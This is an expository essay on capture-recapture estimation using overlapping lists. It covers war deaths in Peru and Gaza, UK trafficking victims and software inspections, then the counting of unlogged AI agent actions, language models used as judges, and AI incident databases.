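From 1980 to 2000 the Peruvian state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. In 2003 statisticians at Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that 69,280 people had died, with a 95% interval of 61,007 to 77,551. They attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path, 30% to the state, and 24% to other or unknown perpetrators. Patrick Ball, one of the commission's statisticians, writes in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* that the finding that the guerrillas had killed the most people shocked Peru.

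The records came from the commission's own interviews, the national Ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations. A team of 18 people matched them and found 21,951 different victims. The statisticians then merged the four smallest lists, leaving three lists in total.

The lists differed widely in the share of deaths attributed to each perpetrator. One human rights organisation attributed 93% of the deaths on its list to the state and 2.5% to the Shining Path. On the commission's list, the shares were 34% and 51%. The commission's list included 9,034 of the 9,336 recorded Shining Path killings. The other five lists had only 707 records of such killings between them, some for the same people.

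According to *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (Rendon, 2012), human rights organisations had collected reports since the 1980s. Before the commission started work, they and the Ombudsman had documented around 9,000 deaths, more than 90% of them caused by the state. Silvio Rendon, an economist, suggests that a family who had already reported a death to two organisations without getting justice might not report it to a third, while a family whom nobody had interviewed before might be very willing to talk. Both tendencies would reduce the overlap between the commission's list and the others.

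Too few Shining Path victims appeared on more than one list for the commission's statisticians to estimate their number directly in most of the country. Instead, in each of 59 regions, they estimated the number of people killed by the Shining Path by subtracting an estimate of the state's victims from an estimate of both groups' victims combined.

Rendon compares this to trapping raccoons and possums on Long Island. A biologist who recaptures many raccoons but no possums could estimate both species together and subtract the raccoons. However, the combined estimate would mix animals that respond very differently to the traps.

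To see what can go wrong, suppose that each side killed 1,000 people in an invented region. The commission recorded 30% of the state's victims and 50% of the Shining Path's, while human rights groups recorded 40% of the state's victims and 2% of the Shining Path's. Within each group of victims, the two lists are independent.

| Killed by | True number | Commission's list | Rights groups' list | Both | Two-list estimate |
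|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Shining Path | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Either | 2,000 | 800 | 420 | 130 | 2,585 |

Subtraction gives 2,585 − 1,000 = 1,585 Shining Path victims, which is 585 too many. The direct estimate is correct here, but it depends on an overlap of ten people. If the overlap had by chance been seven, the estimate would have been 1,429, and if it had been thirteen, 769.

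The commission applied log-linear models to three lists, and these models can allow for some of this difference between the two groups of victims. Manrique-Vallier and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on the original estimate, acknowledge that the quality of the estimates obtained by subtraction depended on how well the models allowed for the difference, which nobody could test.

### The argument over subtraction

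Rendon (2012) estimated only about 28,000 deaths, 60% of them caused by the state. Rendon (2019), in *Capturing Correctly*, used more standard methods and estimated about 48,000, again attributing a much larger share to the state than the commission had. For the Shining Path, he made direct estimates in the nine regions with enough overlap and extrapolated from them to the other 50. His main estimate was 18,341 Shining Path killings, compared with the commission's 31,331.

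In *Reality and risk*, Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019) disputed Rendon's estimates. They had started to match the commission's records with a large government list that was not available in 2003, and the combined lists already documented 17,687 Shining Path killings. In five of Rendon's nine regions, his estimate was lower than the number of documented killings, so it could not be right. The commission's estimate was never below the documented number in those regions.

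They also objected that the nine regions were unrepresentative. A region qualified only if its lists shared enough Shining Path victims, and for lists of a given length, a larger overlap means a lower estimate. Extrapolating from such regions to the rest would probably make the total too low. Ball says the commission had rejected this approach in 2003 for that reason.

The third objection came from a simulation that Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020) describe in *Supplemental Materials to “Reality and risk”*. For each of the nine regions, they tried a range of possible true totals and compared the average squared error of the two methods. The direct method had the larger error in three regions for every total compatible with the documented deaths, and in the other six whenever the true total was more than 30% above the documented number. They generated the data from a model that satisfied the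 main assumption of log-linear estimation, so the simulation can't show how either method performs when that assumption is false.

In a rejoinder, Rendon called the third argument circular, because larger estimates do better if the true number is large. He also pointed out that 17,687 was much closer to his 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331. He had published two versions of his estimate. In one, he kept deaths without a named perpetrator in a separate category, and 17,687 was just outside the 95% interval. In the other, he assigned those deaths to likely perpetrators, and 17,687 was well inside the interval.

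The comparison with 17,687 is a poor argument because that number counts only known victims and is therefore a minimum. If the total were 18,341, the lists would include 96% of everyone the Shining Path killed, which the overlap makes very unlikely. The older lists had 9,336 Shining Path victims, the government list had 12,442, and they shared 4,090. If the two sets of records were independent, the total would be 9,336 × 12,442 / 4,090, or about 28,400. A total of 18,341 requires an odds ratio of about 0.06 between them, which means the government's interviewers would have been far less likely to record a victim who was on the older lists than one who was not. The commission's estimate of 31,331 requires an odds ratio of about 1.3, which is much more plausible.

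Rendon's other criticism is stronger. Subtracting one fitted model from another also gives a predicted number of Shining Path victims for each pattern of list membership, and in 26 regions some of those predictions were negative. In another 14, the chosen model fitted the data perfectly, which Rendon took as a sign of overfitting. By his count, only one of 58 regions met the commission's own standards, and he called for the statisticians to retract the estimates. These results are good reasons to distrust the commission's regional figures, even though its national figure for the Shining Path now looks roughly right.

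### The seven-list estimate

The new list came from a government project called the Census for Peace, which collected names between 2001 and 2006. It was not a complete census, despite its name, but it had 20,468 victims, more than any earlier list, with 61% attributed to the Shining Path. Combining it with the six older lists brought the number of documented victims to 34,962, which was enough to rule out Rendon's 2012 estimate of 28,000.

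Manrique-Vallier and colleagues could now estimate Shining Path killings directly, using Manrique-Vallier's latent-class model, which accounts for hidden groups of victims. They first divided victims only by perpetrator and estimated 80,562 deaths, with an interval of 67,470 to 111,808. Much of the excess came from their estimate of 33,840 killings by the state, which fell to 17,621 when they divided the country into 12 regions.

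The three researchers then split five of the regions further, because the latent-class and log-linear models gave different estimates there. In central Ayacucho, for instance, the lists had 3,533 killings by the state. The latent-class model estimated 4,367 and the log-linear model 7,699, although the log-linear model fitted the data badly. To avoid choosing boundaries that gave a convenient answer, two of the researchers ran the calculations and hid the results from the third, who drew the new boundaries from his knowledge of the conflict. The splits gave 26 regions.

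Another problem was that more than 3,000 records did not name a perpetrator. The commission had grouped such deaths with those caused by minor armed groups, so its figures for the state and the Shining Path were too low by an unknown amount. The new model estimated the missing perpetrators and the total number of deaths together. It assigned about 1,900 of the unattributed deaths to the Shining Path, which would bring documented killings by the group to about 19,600. That is more than Rendon's main estimate of all its killings, including undocumented ones.

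The researchers published two final estimates.

| | Shining Path | State | All deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2003 | 31,331 | 20,458 | 69,280 | 61,007 to 77,551 |
| Documented on seven lists | 17,687 | 12,901 | 34,962 | – |
| Seven lists, conservative | 33,736 | 22,331 | 58,234 | 56,741 to 61,289 |
| Seven lists, more liberal | 34,267 | 29,391 | 65,958 | 61,462 to 75,387 |

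The two estimates use the same records and the same kind of model, but start from different assumptions about a victim's chance of being on a list. In most regions, the liberal version treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In three regions, this made the estimated total grow uncontrollably, apparently because many of the lists there had nobody in common, so the researchers had to favour higher chances. The conservative version favours higher chances everywhere, with an average of about two-thirds, which lowers the estimate of unseen deaths. However, this assumption has only about as much weight as three observed cases.

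Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend the conservative estimate. But its 95% interval does not overlap with the liberal estimate's, so neither interval reflects the full uncertainty about the total. If both assumptions seem reasonable, plausible totals range from about 57,000 to 75,000.

The new list largely settled the dispute about the Shining Path. The two estimates of its killings differ by less than 2%, and both are close to the commission's. The number killed by the state is much less certain, and accounts for about 7,000 of the 7,700-death difference between the totals. The probability that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is close to 100% in the conservative version and about 90% in the liberal one. The new estimates are not a fully independent check on the commission's, because the same people worked on both and reused the commission's records. Even with seven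 lists, the assumption that links listed to unlisted victims can't be tested.

### Deaths in Gaza

A better check is to estimate the same number by a method that doesn't use lists, as researchers have done for violent deaths in Gaza after October 7, 2023.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, compared three lists of people who had died from traumatic injuries by June 30, 2024. The lists came from hospital records, an online survey by the Palestinian Ministry of Health, and obituaries on social media. They filled in missing values, fitted models with different kinds of dependence between the lists, and averaged the results. This gave an estimate of 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. *Gaza*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives the ministry's count for the period as 37,877,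 about 41% below that estimate.

Two of the three lists were the ministry's, so they could easily depend on each other. Families may have used the online survey mainly for deaths that the hospitals had missed, which would push the odds ratio below 1, or the same well-connected families may have appeared on both lists, which would push it above 1. The estimate also depended on the choice of model. In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), the intervals from the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332.

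Spagat and colleagues surveyed households instead. Between December 30, 2024, and January 5, 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 randomly chosen places. In each, they asked one person to name everyone who had lived in the household on October 6, 2023, and then what had happened to each of them. Listing the members first was meant to stop people from adding relatives who had lived elsewhere. Of the households they approached, 97% took part. The sample had 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match the population before the war, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths.

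| | Three lists | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| End of period | June 30, 2024 | January 5, 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% interval | 55,298 to 78,525 | 63,600 to 86,800 |
| Ministry's count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Ministry's undercount | 41% | 34.7% |
| Undercount at the ends of the interval | 32% to 52% | 23% to 43% |

Spagat and colleagues put the undercount in the earlier study at 39.1% rather than 41%, which implies a ministry count of about 39,100 for that period. They say the closeness of 34.7% and 39.1% is a rare validation of one method by the other and strengthens confidence in both.

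The agreement between the two estimates is good evidence that the ministry counted too few violent deaths. Its count is below the lower end of both intervals and below the lowest figure from the plausible three-list models, although critics had accused it of inflating the toll. The survey used neither overlapping lists nor the ministry's records, so a mistake about how the three lists depend on each other would not have affected it.

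The agreement is weaker evidence about the exact size of the undercount, as the last row of the table shows. The two studies also cover different periods. If the ministry's count had been equally complete throughout, the survey would imply about 58,000 deaths by the end of June 2024, with an interval of roughly 49,000 to 67,000. That counts against the three-list models with the highest totals but does little to help choose among the others. A total 10% below 64,260, about the reduction the doubly robust method produced, would fit the survey just as well.

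Fighting kept the survey's interviewers out of Northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, where 20–22% of the pre-war population remained, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas instead. If death rates were higher among those who had stayed, the estimate could rise by 7–27%. The survey also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers found that this team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that prioritized families with casualties, and they saw no sign of poor interviewing.

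Both studies probably missed some of the same deaths. Interviewers couldn't visit a household in which nobody had survived, and such a household had nobody at home to fill in an online form or write an obituary, although hospital records might include its members. Because both methods tend to miss these deaths, their estimates could agree and still be too low.

### Trafficking victims in the United Kingdom

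In 2014 the British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of trafficking in the country in 2013. It was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The statistician Bernard Silverman calculated it from six lists, which came from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, police forces, government bodies, the National Crime Agency, and members of the public. The lists contained 2,744 different people, so the estimate implied that about three-quarters of victims were on none of the lists.

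Only about 9% of the 2,744 people were on more than one list. Silverman built the model by adding interactions between pairs of lists one at a time. The interval of 10,000 to 13,000 does not account for the possibility that this model was wrong.

Silverman later combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, which left five lists, and fitted all 1,024 models that had only pairwise interactions. Most of the estimates were close to the original, but a separate group of models, including the one with the best BIC score, gave much larger totals. He noticed this only after changing a setting in the software, because its standard plot left out extreme estimates. The ten best models by AIC all gave totals of 17,000 or less.

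The large totals disappeared when he left out the list of reports from the public. Those reports may have lacked the details needed to match them with other records. Of the 336 people on that list, only 20 (6%) were matched to any other list, compared with 43% for local authorities and between 14% and 18% for the rest. If some of the unmatched people were also on other lists, the missed matches would have made the estimate too high.

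| Method | With reports from the public | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Adding interactions one at a time | 11,300 (9,900 to 13,100) | 11,000 (9,600 to 12,800) |
| Averaging over many models | 23,000 (10,400 to 33,300) | 11,400 (9,500 to 13,500) |
| Latent-class model | 22,000 (15,100 to 35,200) | 12,000 (10,100 to 14,500) |

The original method gives about 11,000 whether or not a single list is removed, while the estimates from the other two fall by roughly half when it is. The agreement in the last column supports the original figure, but all three methods could be wrong in the same way because they use the same records, which contain no information about victims who avoided every organisation. Silverman used a further method of his own to estimate the total at about 12,300, with an interval of 11,000 to 14,000.

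In 2019 Whitehead, Jackson, Balch and Francis criticized the British estimate, calling the method unreliable for this purpose. Several of the researchers behind the main trafficking studies replied that the critics had misunderstood the method, and each side then published another response. Binette and Steorts report that the two sides disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound, how stable the results were, and how accurate the estimates were in practice. The critics seem to have been right to worry about stability, given what Silverman found when he reexamined his own data.

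Binette and Steorts found more instability in a newer version of the stepwise method, which uses a bootstrap. With one published threshold for adding interactions, the British data gave an interval of about 10,000 to 15,000. With a very slightly stricter threshold, the interval widened to 10,000 to 30,000, even though a stricter threshold should favour simpler models and steadier results.

They also added the 2,744 people to the data in random order, recalculating the estimate after each one. They call the narrow interval a fluke because, with a few people more or fewer, it widened to between about 4 and 12 times the number of known victims, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000.

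### Testing the method on a known list

Neither side in the dispute could compare an estimate with the true number of victims, so Binette and Steorts used Hook and Regal's check, treating one list at a time as the whole population.

British local authorities, for example, had listed 94 people. Forty of them were also on at least one other list, and three of those were on two or more others. Binette and Steorts applied each method to only the records of those 40 people to see how close its estimate of the total came to 94.

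They repeated this with every list in five sets of trafficking data, keeping the cases in which at least 30 people were also on other lists. That left 11 tests from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. In one of the Dutch tests, nobody was on more than one of the remaining lists, and they left it out of the average errors.

They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of half the true number counts as an error of the same size as an estimate of double. The table shows their results converted back to ordinary ratios.

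| Method | Average estimate, as a share of the true number | Typical error, as a factor | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise method with bootstrap | 84% | 1.9 | 90% |
| Independent lists | 75% | 1.7 | 88% |
| Averaging over many models | 71% | 1.8 | 80% |
| Latent-class model | 59% | 2.1 | 60% |

All four methods gave estimates that were too low on average, and the typical error was a factor of about two. Their 95% intervals contained the true number less than 95% of the time, although the coverage figures are rough because there were so few tests. Assuming that the lists were independent worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. The lower ends of the intervals were below the true number in every test except the Dutch test with no overlap.

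Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, which seems generous for anyone who needs an accurate total. If the British estimate of 11,300 were wrong by a factor of 1.9, the true number could be about 6,000 or about 21,000, both outside the published range of 10,000 to 13,000. The results are more encouraging for someone who only needs a minimum number of victims.

The check may also be easier than the real task. A public body already knew about everyone on the local authorities' list, whereas an unlisted victim may be locked in a house and unable to contact anyone. Restricting the data to people on one list removes many of the differences that make the whole population hard to estimate. It can also remove some of the dependence between lists, which might explain why the independence model did so well. But most of the tests had very little overlap between lists, which probably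 made them harder than estimating a national total from the full data.

### What improved the estimates

In Peru, adding a new kind of list made more difference than using a better model. The human rights organisations and the Ombudsman attributed more than 90% of deaths to the state. After the commission did its own interviews, the state and the Shining Path had similar numbers of documented victims. When the government's list was included, the Shining Path accounted for 51% of documented deaths and the state for 37%. The early lists shared so few victims of the Shining Path that no model could have reliably estimated how many went unrecorded.

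An extra list is less useful if it finds the same sort of people as the existing lists. Binette and Steorts calculated the bias for populations in which some people are harder to find than others on every list. They kept the share of people on no list at about three-quarters. The bias fell considerably between two lists and three, but using up to six made little further difference. A regulator with three databases of press reports would therefore probably gain more from hospital records or insurance claims than from a fourth press database.

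Matching the records takes most of the work. The agency behind Peru's Census for Peace had closed and its digital archive was lost, so Manrique-Vallier and colleagues had to extract about 51,000 names from PDF files with text-recognition software and check them by hand. After they removed duplicates and incomplete names, 20,468 people remained. They went through the records by given name and then by each of the two surnames, using dates and places to tell similar names apart, and then reviewed every group of more than two matching records. The final model needed only about 100 hours of computer time.

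They also needed permission to see the victims' names, because the commission had published its records without them and nobody could have matched those records to the new list. In trafficking research, a trusted person often does the matching and gives the statistician only the number of people in each combination of lists, so the statistician can't look for missed matches. Statisticians would face the same difficulty if AI incident databases removed company and product names before sharing their records.

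An outside check is more informative than a good fit to the lists. In the British data, BIC favoured a model from the group with the largest totals, and the fit did not reveal that the public's reports might be badly matched. The Gaza survey could test an estimate because the causes of its errors were mostly different from those of the estimate's errors. It was also fairly quick, with ten teams of two interviewers completing the fieldwork in a week. To check a list of AI systems in a similar way, researchers could visit a random sample of public agencies and ask which systems they use.

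## Counting AI agents' actions that no log recorded

Software can count an AI agent's actions as they happen, so researchers can check an estimate of those actions against a complete count, which they can't do for war deaths. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used such a count to test capture-recapture on agents' logs. An action here is a step that changes something or sends data out, such as editing a customer's order or sending an email.

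Auditors rely on logs to find out what an agent did. Cryptographic methods can show that nobody has altered a log, but they can't show that it is complete, because a record that no program wrote leaves no gap. If one trusted counter numbers every action, its last number is the total, so no estimate is needed. Theodoro studied the harder case where several programs act without a shared counter and every log can lose records.

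### Three logs and a separate ledger

For the main test, Theodoro recorded 216 sessions in which agents worked through queues of tickets. Two programs then replayed the sessions at their original pace. A ledger counted every action, and neither the logs nor the estimator used it.

Two of the three lists were telemetry logs, which software sends out to report its own activity. One came from the programs that made the calls and the other from the servers that received them, and each log passed through its own relay. The third list recorded the end state, meaning what the system contained when the run ended and which messages had gone out. It missed the roughly 40% of actions that later actions had overwritten or undone.

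Theodoro planned 420 runs of about two minutes each. Sixty runs had no failures. In the 300 runs of the primary condition, he shut down both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. In the last 60, the relays failed at separate times and one of the two programs shut down permanently. He didn't simulate any losses or write code to delete records, so any records missing from the telemetry logs were real losses.

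He chose the two-list formula as the estimator in advance. One list was every action on either telemetry log, and the other was the end state. Across the usable runs of the primary condition, the telemetry logs together had 76,617 actions, the end state had 55,517, and 46,294 were in both. The formula gives 76,617 × 55,517 / 46,294, or about 91,880. The ledger's total was 92,092.

Errors in individual runs partly cancel out in those totals, so Theodoro scored each run separately. A relay outage removes many neighbouring records at once, so the overlap varies more than the usual interval allows for. He therefore widened each interval according to how much the pattern of list membership varied between sessions.

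### How often the interval was right

Theodoro's criterion, also fixed in advance, was that the runs had to establish that the 95% interval contains the true number at least 90% of the time. Before looking at any estimates, he excluded 23 of the 300 primary runs for faults such as late calls. The interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97%. Allowing for chance, coverage is between 94.4% and 98.5%, so the estimator met the criterion. If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the interval succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, and the estimator does not meet the criterion because the range for coverage, 85.7% to 92.6%, extends below 90%.

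Most of the excluded runs happened around when the test laptop went to sleep, or while it was on battery power. Twenty of the 23 still left a full record, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those. Counting those 19 as successes gives 288 of 300. The exclusions therefore probably didn't make the result look much better, although Theodoro made this calculation only after seeing the outcome.

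A more serious concern is that the runs were not independent, because each one drew 24 sessions from a pool of 72 that it shared with 99 other runs. If this sharing makes the variance of the coverage figure more than about four times what independent runs would give, even the 277 usable runs are not enough to establish 90%. Theodoro's best estimate of this factor is about three, but the true value could be more than seven.

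On average, about 23 of a run's roughly 332 actions were missing from every log. The estimate's median error was about four actions, or 1% of the total but 17% of the missing ones. A simpler method, counting gaps in the numbered requests, was more accurate in no more than 54 runs.

Chapman's formula with its ordinary, narrower interval gave almost the same estimates from the same two lists, but that interval contained the true number in only 250 of the 277 runs. Theodoro also tried an interval that allowed any odds ratio from 1 to 1.5 between the lists. It contained the true number in 271 runs and was about a quarter wider than his main interval, but he chose that range of odds ratios after seeing the results.

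### Why the end state carried the estimate

When Theodoro left out the end state and compared the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. On average, the estimate was 54 actions too low.

The programs' log missed about 19% of actions and the servers' log about 30%. If the losses had been independent, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both logs. The actual share was 17%, because the same outage hit both relays. These shares imply an odds ratio of roughly 40 between the two logs' losses. Most of the recorded actions were in both logs, and this large overlap made the logs look nearly complete. Theodoro designed the outage to hit both relays, so the result doesn't apply to telemetry logs that fail separately.

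The end state misses an action when a later one overwrites it, which has little to do with whether a relay was running at the time. The end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so it was close to independent of the combined logs overall. Individual runs were further from independence. For half of them, the odds ratio needed to make the estimate exactly right was between 0.83 and 1.29.

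This near-independence came partly from Theodoro spreading the start times over 100 seconds, so that each outage hit different sessions at different stages. This mattered because the end state showed 81% of the actions in the last fifth of a session but only 44% of those in the first fifth, which later steps had often undone. If all the sessions had started together and an outage had removed the records of the first fifth of each, the estimate would have been about 0.3 actions too low for every action lost. An outage in the last fifth would have made the estimate too high.

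A list of another kind can also overlap too little with the first. In an earlier study of mathematics textbooks, Takamatsu and colleagues compared citations that gave a theorem's label with citations that gave its name. Only 21% of the citations by label were also on the list of citations by name, partly because an author who gives one doesn't need to give the other. The small overlap made the estimated total too high.

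### Failures without a warning

Before the live test, Theodoro ran four studies on complete logs, simulating the removal of records. His estimator was a log-linear model of three lists, and he used BIC to choose the pairwise interactions. The table compares the estimator's interval coverage with and without each problem.

| Problem | Coverage with the problem | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
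| Inexact matching, back-office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A route that no log itemises | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Loss that depends on the action | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Theodoro matched records inexactly, by what each action did, so he sometimes paired records of two different actions that had the same effect. On back-office tasks, coverage was 94% with his first set of random losses, and the method seemed to pass, but coverage averaged 89.3% over thirty new sets. Duplicates lowered coverage even more than bad matches did, to 9.4% when 5% of the lines appeared twice in all three logs.

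The unitemised route was a tool that carries out many operations in one call. The ledger counted each operation, but the telemetry logs recorded only the call. Theodoro had predicted that 5–30% of actions would go through this tool, but 86% did. The intervals became several times wider and still missed the true number in about a quarter of the trials. When each operation had its own record, the intervals again contained the true number in 94.9% of trials. In another study, each operation had its own record but a log could lose all the records of one call together, and the intervals contained the true number only 46.9% of the time.

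For the fourth row, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for the kinds of action that the end state couldn't show. The actions missing from telemetry were then harder to find in the end state too, which broke the assumption behind the estimate. The intervals were barely wider, so an auditor would have seen a result that looked ordinary but was usually wrong. When he repeated the test with new random losses, coverage was 25.4%. When he raised the loss rate by four-fifths, coverage returned to 90.7%, but only because the average interval was 1,903 actions wide instead of 39.

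In a repeat of the test where logs lost entries in blocks, the wider interval from the live study raised coverage from 56.6% to 95.2%. When all three logs of a session shared the same unusually high or low loss rate, it raised coverage only from 43% to 50%.

The estimator's output did not reveal the problem in any of these cases. Although it indicated that actions were missing, it did so almost every time, with or without the unitemised route.

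A sequence counter, which detects gaps in numbered records, had different strengths and weaknesses. When records went missing one at a time, its interval was as reliable as the three-list estimate's and about a third narrower. It also kept 95% coverage when the chance of losing a record depended on the action. But its coverage fell to zero when records went missing in blocks, and almost to zero when 5% of actions never received a number.

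### Six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the estimate can be relied on under six conditions, which someone has to check by studying how the logs work:

1. No counter that numbers every action is available. If there is one, the auditor should use it.
2. The analyst can match records exactly, for instance by an identifier that the software adds outside the AI model's control.
3. At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch as one.
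4. One list is of a different kind from the others.
5. The actions that the other logs lose together are as visible on that list as the rest.
6. The interval allows for records that go missing in blocks.

The fifth condition applies the identifying assumption to a new setting and is the hardest to check. A reviewer can find out whether two logs pass through the same relay, but can't tell from a diagram whether the lost actions were the kind that later steps undo. Theodoro's software checks some of the conditions against a description of the logs, but it can't check that the description is true or that the logs lose records independently.

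The live test met these conditions together, so it can't show how much each one matters. It also used a single setup, with one outage per run in the primary condition. The sessions were replays, and a live agent might have retried after a lost reply. Theodoro chose the estimator after a pilot on the same system, and set the mix of tasks so that about two-fifths of the actions would not be visible in the end state.

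Theodoro is the study's only author, and an AI coding assistant wrote the code, the analysis scripts and the text under his direction. The assistant also prepared the document that fixed the criteria, and he read its final version only after the runs. The document did include a prediction, based on the pilot, that the study would not meet the coverage criterion.

### Software inspectors as lists

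Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program or document. Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects before testing. If testers found half of the planted defects, they had presumably found about half of the real ones too. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. S. L. Basin instead compared the defects that two testers had found separately, which required no planting.

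In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues applied this method to inspections in which several people read a design document separately and then meet. Each inspector's findings form one list, and the population of defects is closed because everyone reads the same version. Nobody knew the true number of defects in the 13 sessions they studied, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak evidence because they couldn't take into account defects they had all missed.

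*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reported a stronger test, using requirements documents that each had between 15 and 29 known defects. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected the documents. To see how many inspectors the method needs, the researchers estimated the number of defects using the results from every possible group of two inspectors, then three, and so on.

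The estimates were usually too low, and no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best practical model had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the best models had median errors of 5–16%. These models allowed for some defects being easier to find than others. Also allowing for differences in the inspectors' ability did little to improve the estimates, perhaps because the inspectors were all experienced. Estimators based on Anne Chao's work had median errors closer to zero, but with few inspectors they occasionally gave totals several times too high.

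Briand and colleagues point out that underestimating is the more harmful mistake here, because a team may stop inspecting a document that still has many defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that unmet assumptions made estimates too low. They proposed sorting defects into easier and harder groups and applying a correction based on experience.

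Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most studies had evaluated models. A majority recommended the same model as Briand and colleagues, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others and estimates the number of unseen defects largely from those that only one inspector found. There was still little experience of using the models, and the reviewers called for more reports from real projects.

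Inspectors sometimes can't tell whether they have found the same defect, for instance when a product consists of many identical parts. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the analyst can then use the counts alone, provided that both inspectors examine many items. Items with more defects give both inspectors higher counts, so the counts rise and fall together. The formula is

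defects per item = (mean count of inspector 1 × mean count of inspector 2) / covariance of the counts.

If the means are 4 and 7 and the covariance is 2.8, there are about 10 defects per item. This method is less precise and also assumes that defects fall on items at random with the same average rate. With 100 items like these, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 2.5. If some items are worse made than others, the covariance increases and the estimate is too low. The estimate would also be too low if someone used monthly totals from two anonymised incident databases while AI use was growing, because both totals would rise over time.

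### Language models as lists

Some researchers now treat the outputs of large language models as lists. Theodoro describes two examples from 2026. Daishiro Hirashima had a model audit web applications for security flaws from several angles, then estimated how complete the audit was by treating the findings from each angle as one list. Parit Kansal used the method to count errors in data labels, with several language models as judges. The intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

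Models may be poor substitutes for independent inspectors because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine leading models from seven families on questions that 100 people had each answered. Together, the models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. An analyst who treated their findings as nine independent lists would probably see a large overlap and conclude that few errors remained undetected.

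Repeating one model's search has a similar weakness. More runs can show how much its findings vary by chance, but they reveal little about bugs the model can't recognise. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents reported with those that human maintainers had fixed. All five runs of one model together found only 26.7% of the fixed bugs. Comparing the model's reports with a different kind of list, the maintainers' fixes, revealed how much it had missed.

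An analyst can instead measure a judge's error rates on a sample that a person has checked, and use them to correct the judge's count. If the judge flags a share q of all labels, the estimated share of wrong labels is

(q − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used this formula on sets of images that are difficult for AI systems to classify. For part of one set, the formula gave an estimate that 39% of labels were wrong, with an interval of 30–49%, close to the share a human annotator found directly. On another set, ImageNet-A, two AI judges jointly flagged only one of the 14 labels the annotator considered wrong. Their true-positive rate was therefore about 7%, barely above their false-positive rate of 1%, and the formula divides by the difference between them, which was close to zero. The estimate was 43%, with an interval of 16–70%.

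For some decisions, the number of undiscovered defects matters less than how often people will encounter them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates this frequency from a sample of users' encounters with defects, dividing the number of defects that appear exactly once by the number of encounters. If a sample contains 1,000 encounters and 12 defects appear only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect is 1.2%. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is never lower than the true chance. A thousand defects that almost nobody encounters would barely affect it, but would make an estimate of the total number of defects unreliable. The encounters must be a random sample of what users experience, which voluntary reports are not.

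### From logs to public lists

The causes of failure in Theodoro's tests have close equivalents in public lists. If journalists spend a month covering an election, every press-based database will probably miss the same AI incidents, just as both telemetry logs missed the same actions. Lists may also miss many incidents at once, for example when a newspaper closes its technology desk, so an ordinary interval would be too narrow.

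The high success rate is much less likely to carry over to public reports of AI incidents. These reports share no identifier, whereas software had stamped matching identifiers on the telemetry records. Editors of public databases also read one another's work, while the end-state record was made without access to the telemetry. In the live test, 93% of actions were on at least one list, so a 17% error in the unseen count changed the total by only about 1%. If three-quarters of all cases were unseen, the same error would change the total by about 13%.

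A company could repeat Theodoro's test on its own systems, using a temporary ledger to check whether the estimate works there before relying on it. The test can't be repeated for all the AI incidents in a country, because nobody can keep such a ledger of them.

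## AI incidents in overlapping databases

There appears to be no published capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. The closest work is Theodoro's, on the logged actions of AI agents. But several public databases list incidents, and researchers have merged some of them, so much of the data needed for an estimate exists.

### How an incident gets onto each list

The AI Incident Database grows when somebody submits a news report through a public web form and an editor accepts it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents there in March 2025, with between 1 and 58 reports each. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a later figure of 1,140. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant found most of the first cases by following two people's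 collections of links and reading the first three pages of related Google searches. The same document advises readers to treat the database as representing only "public incidents".

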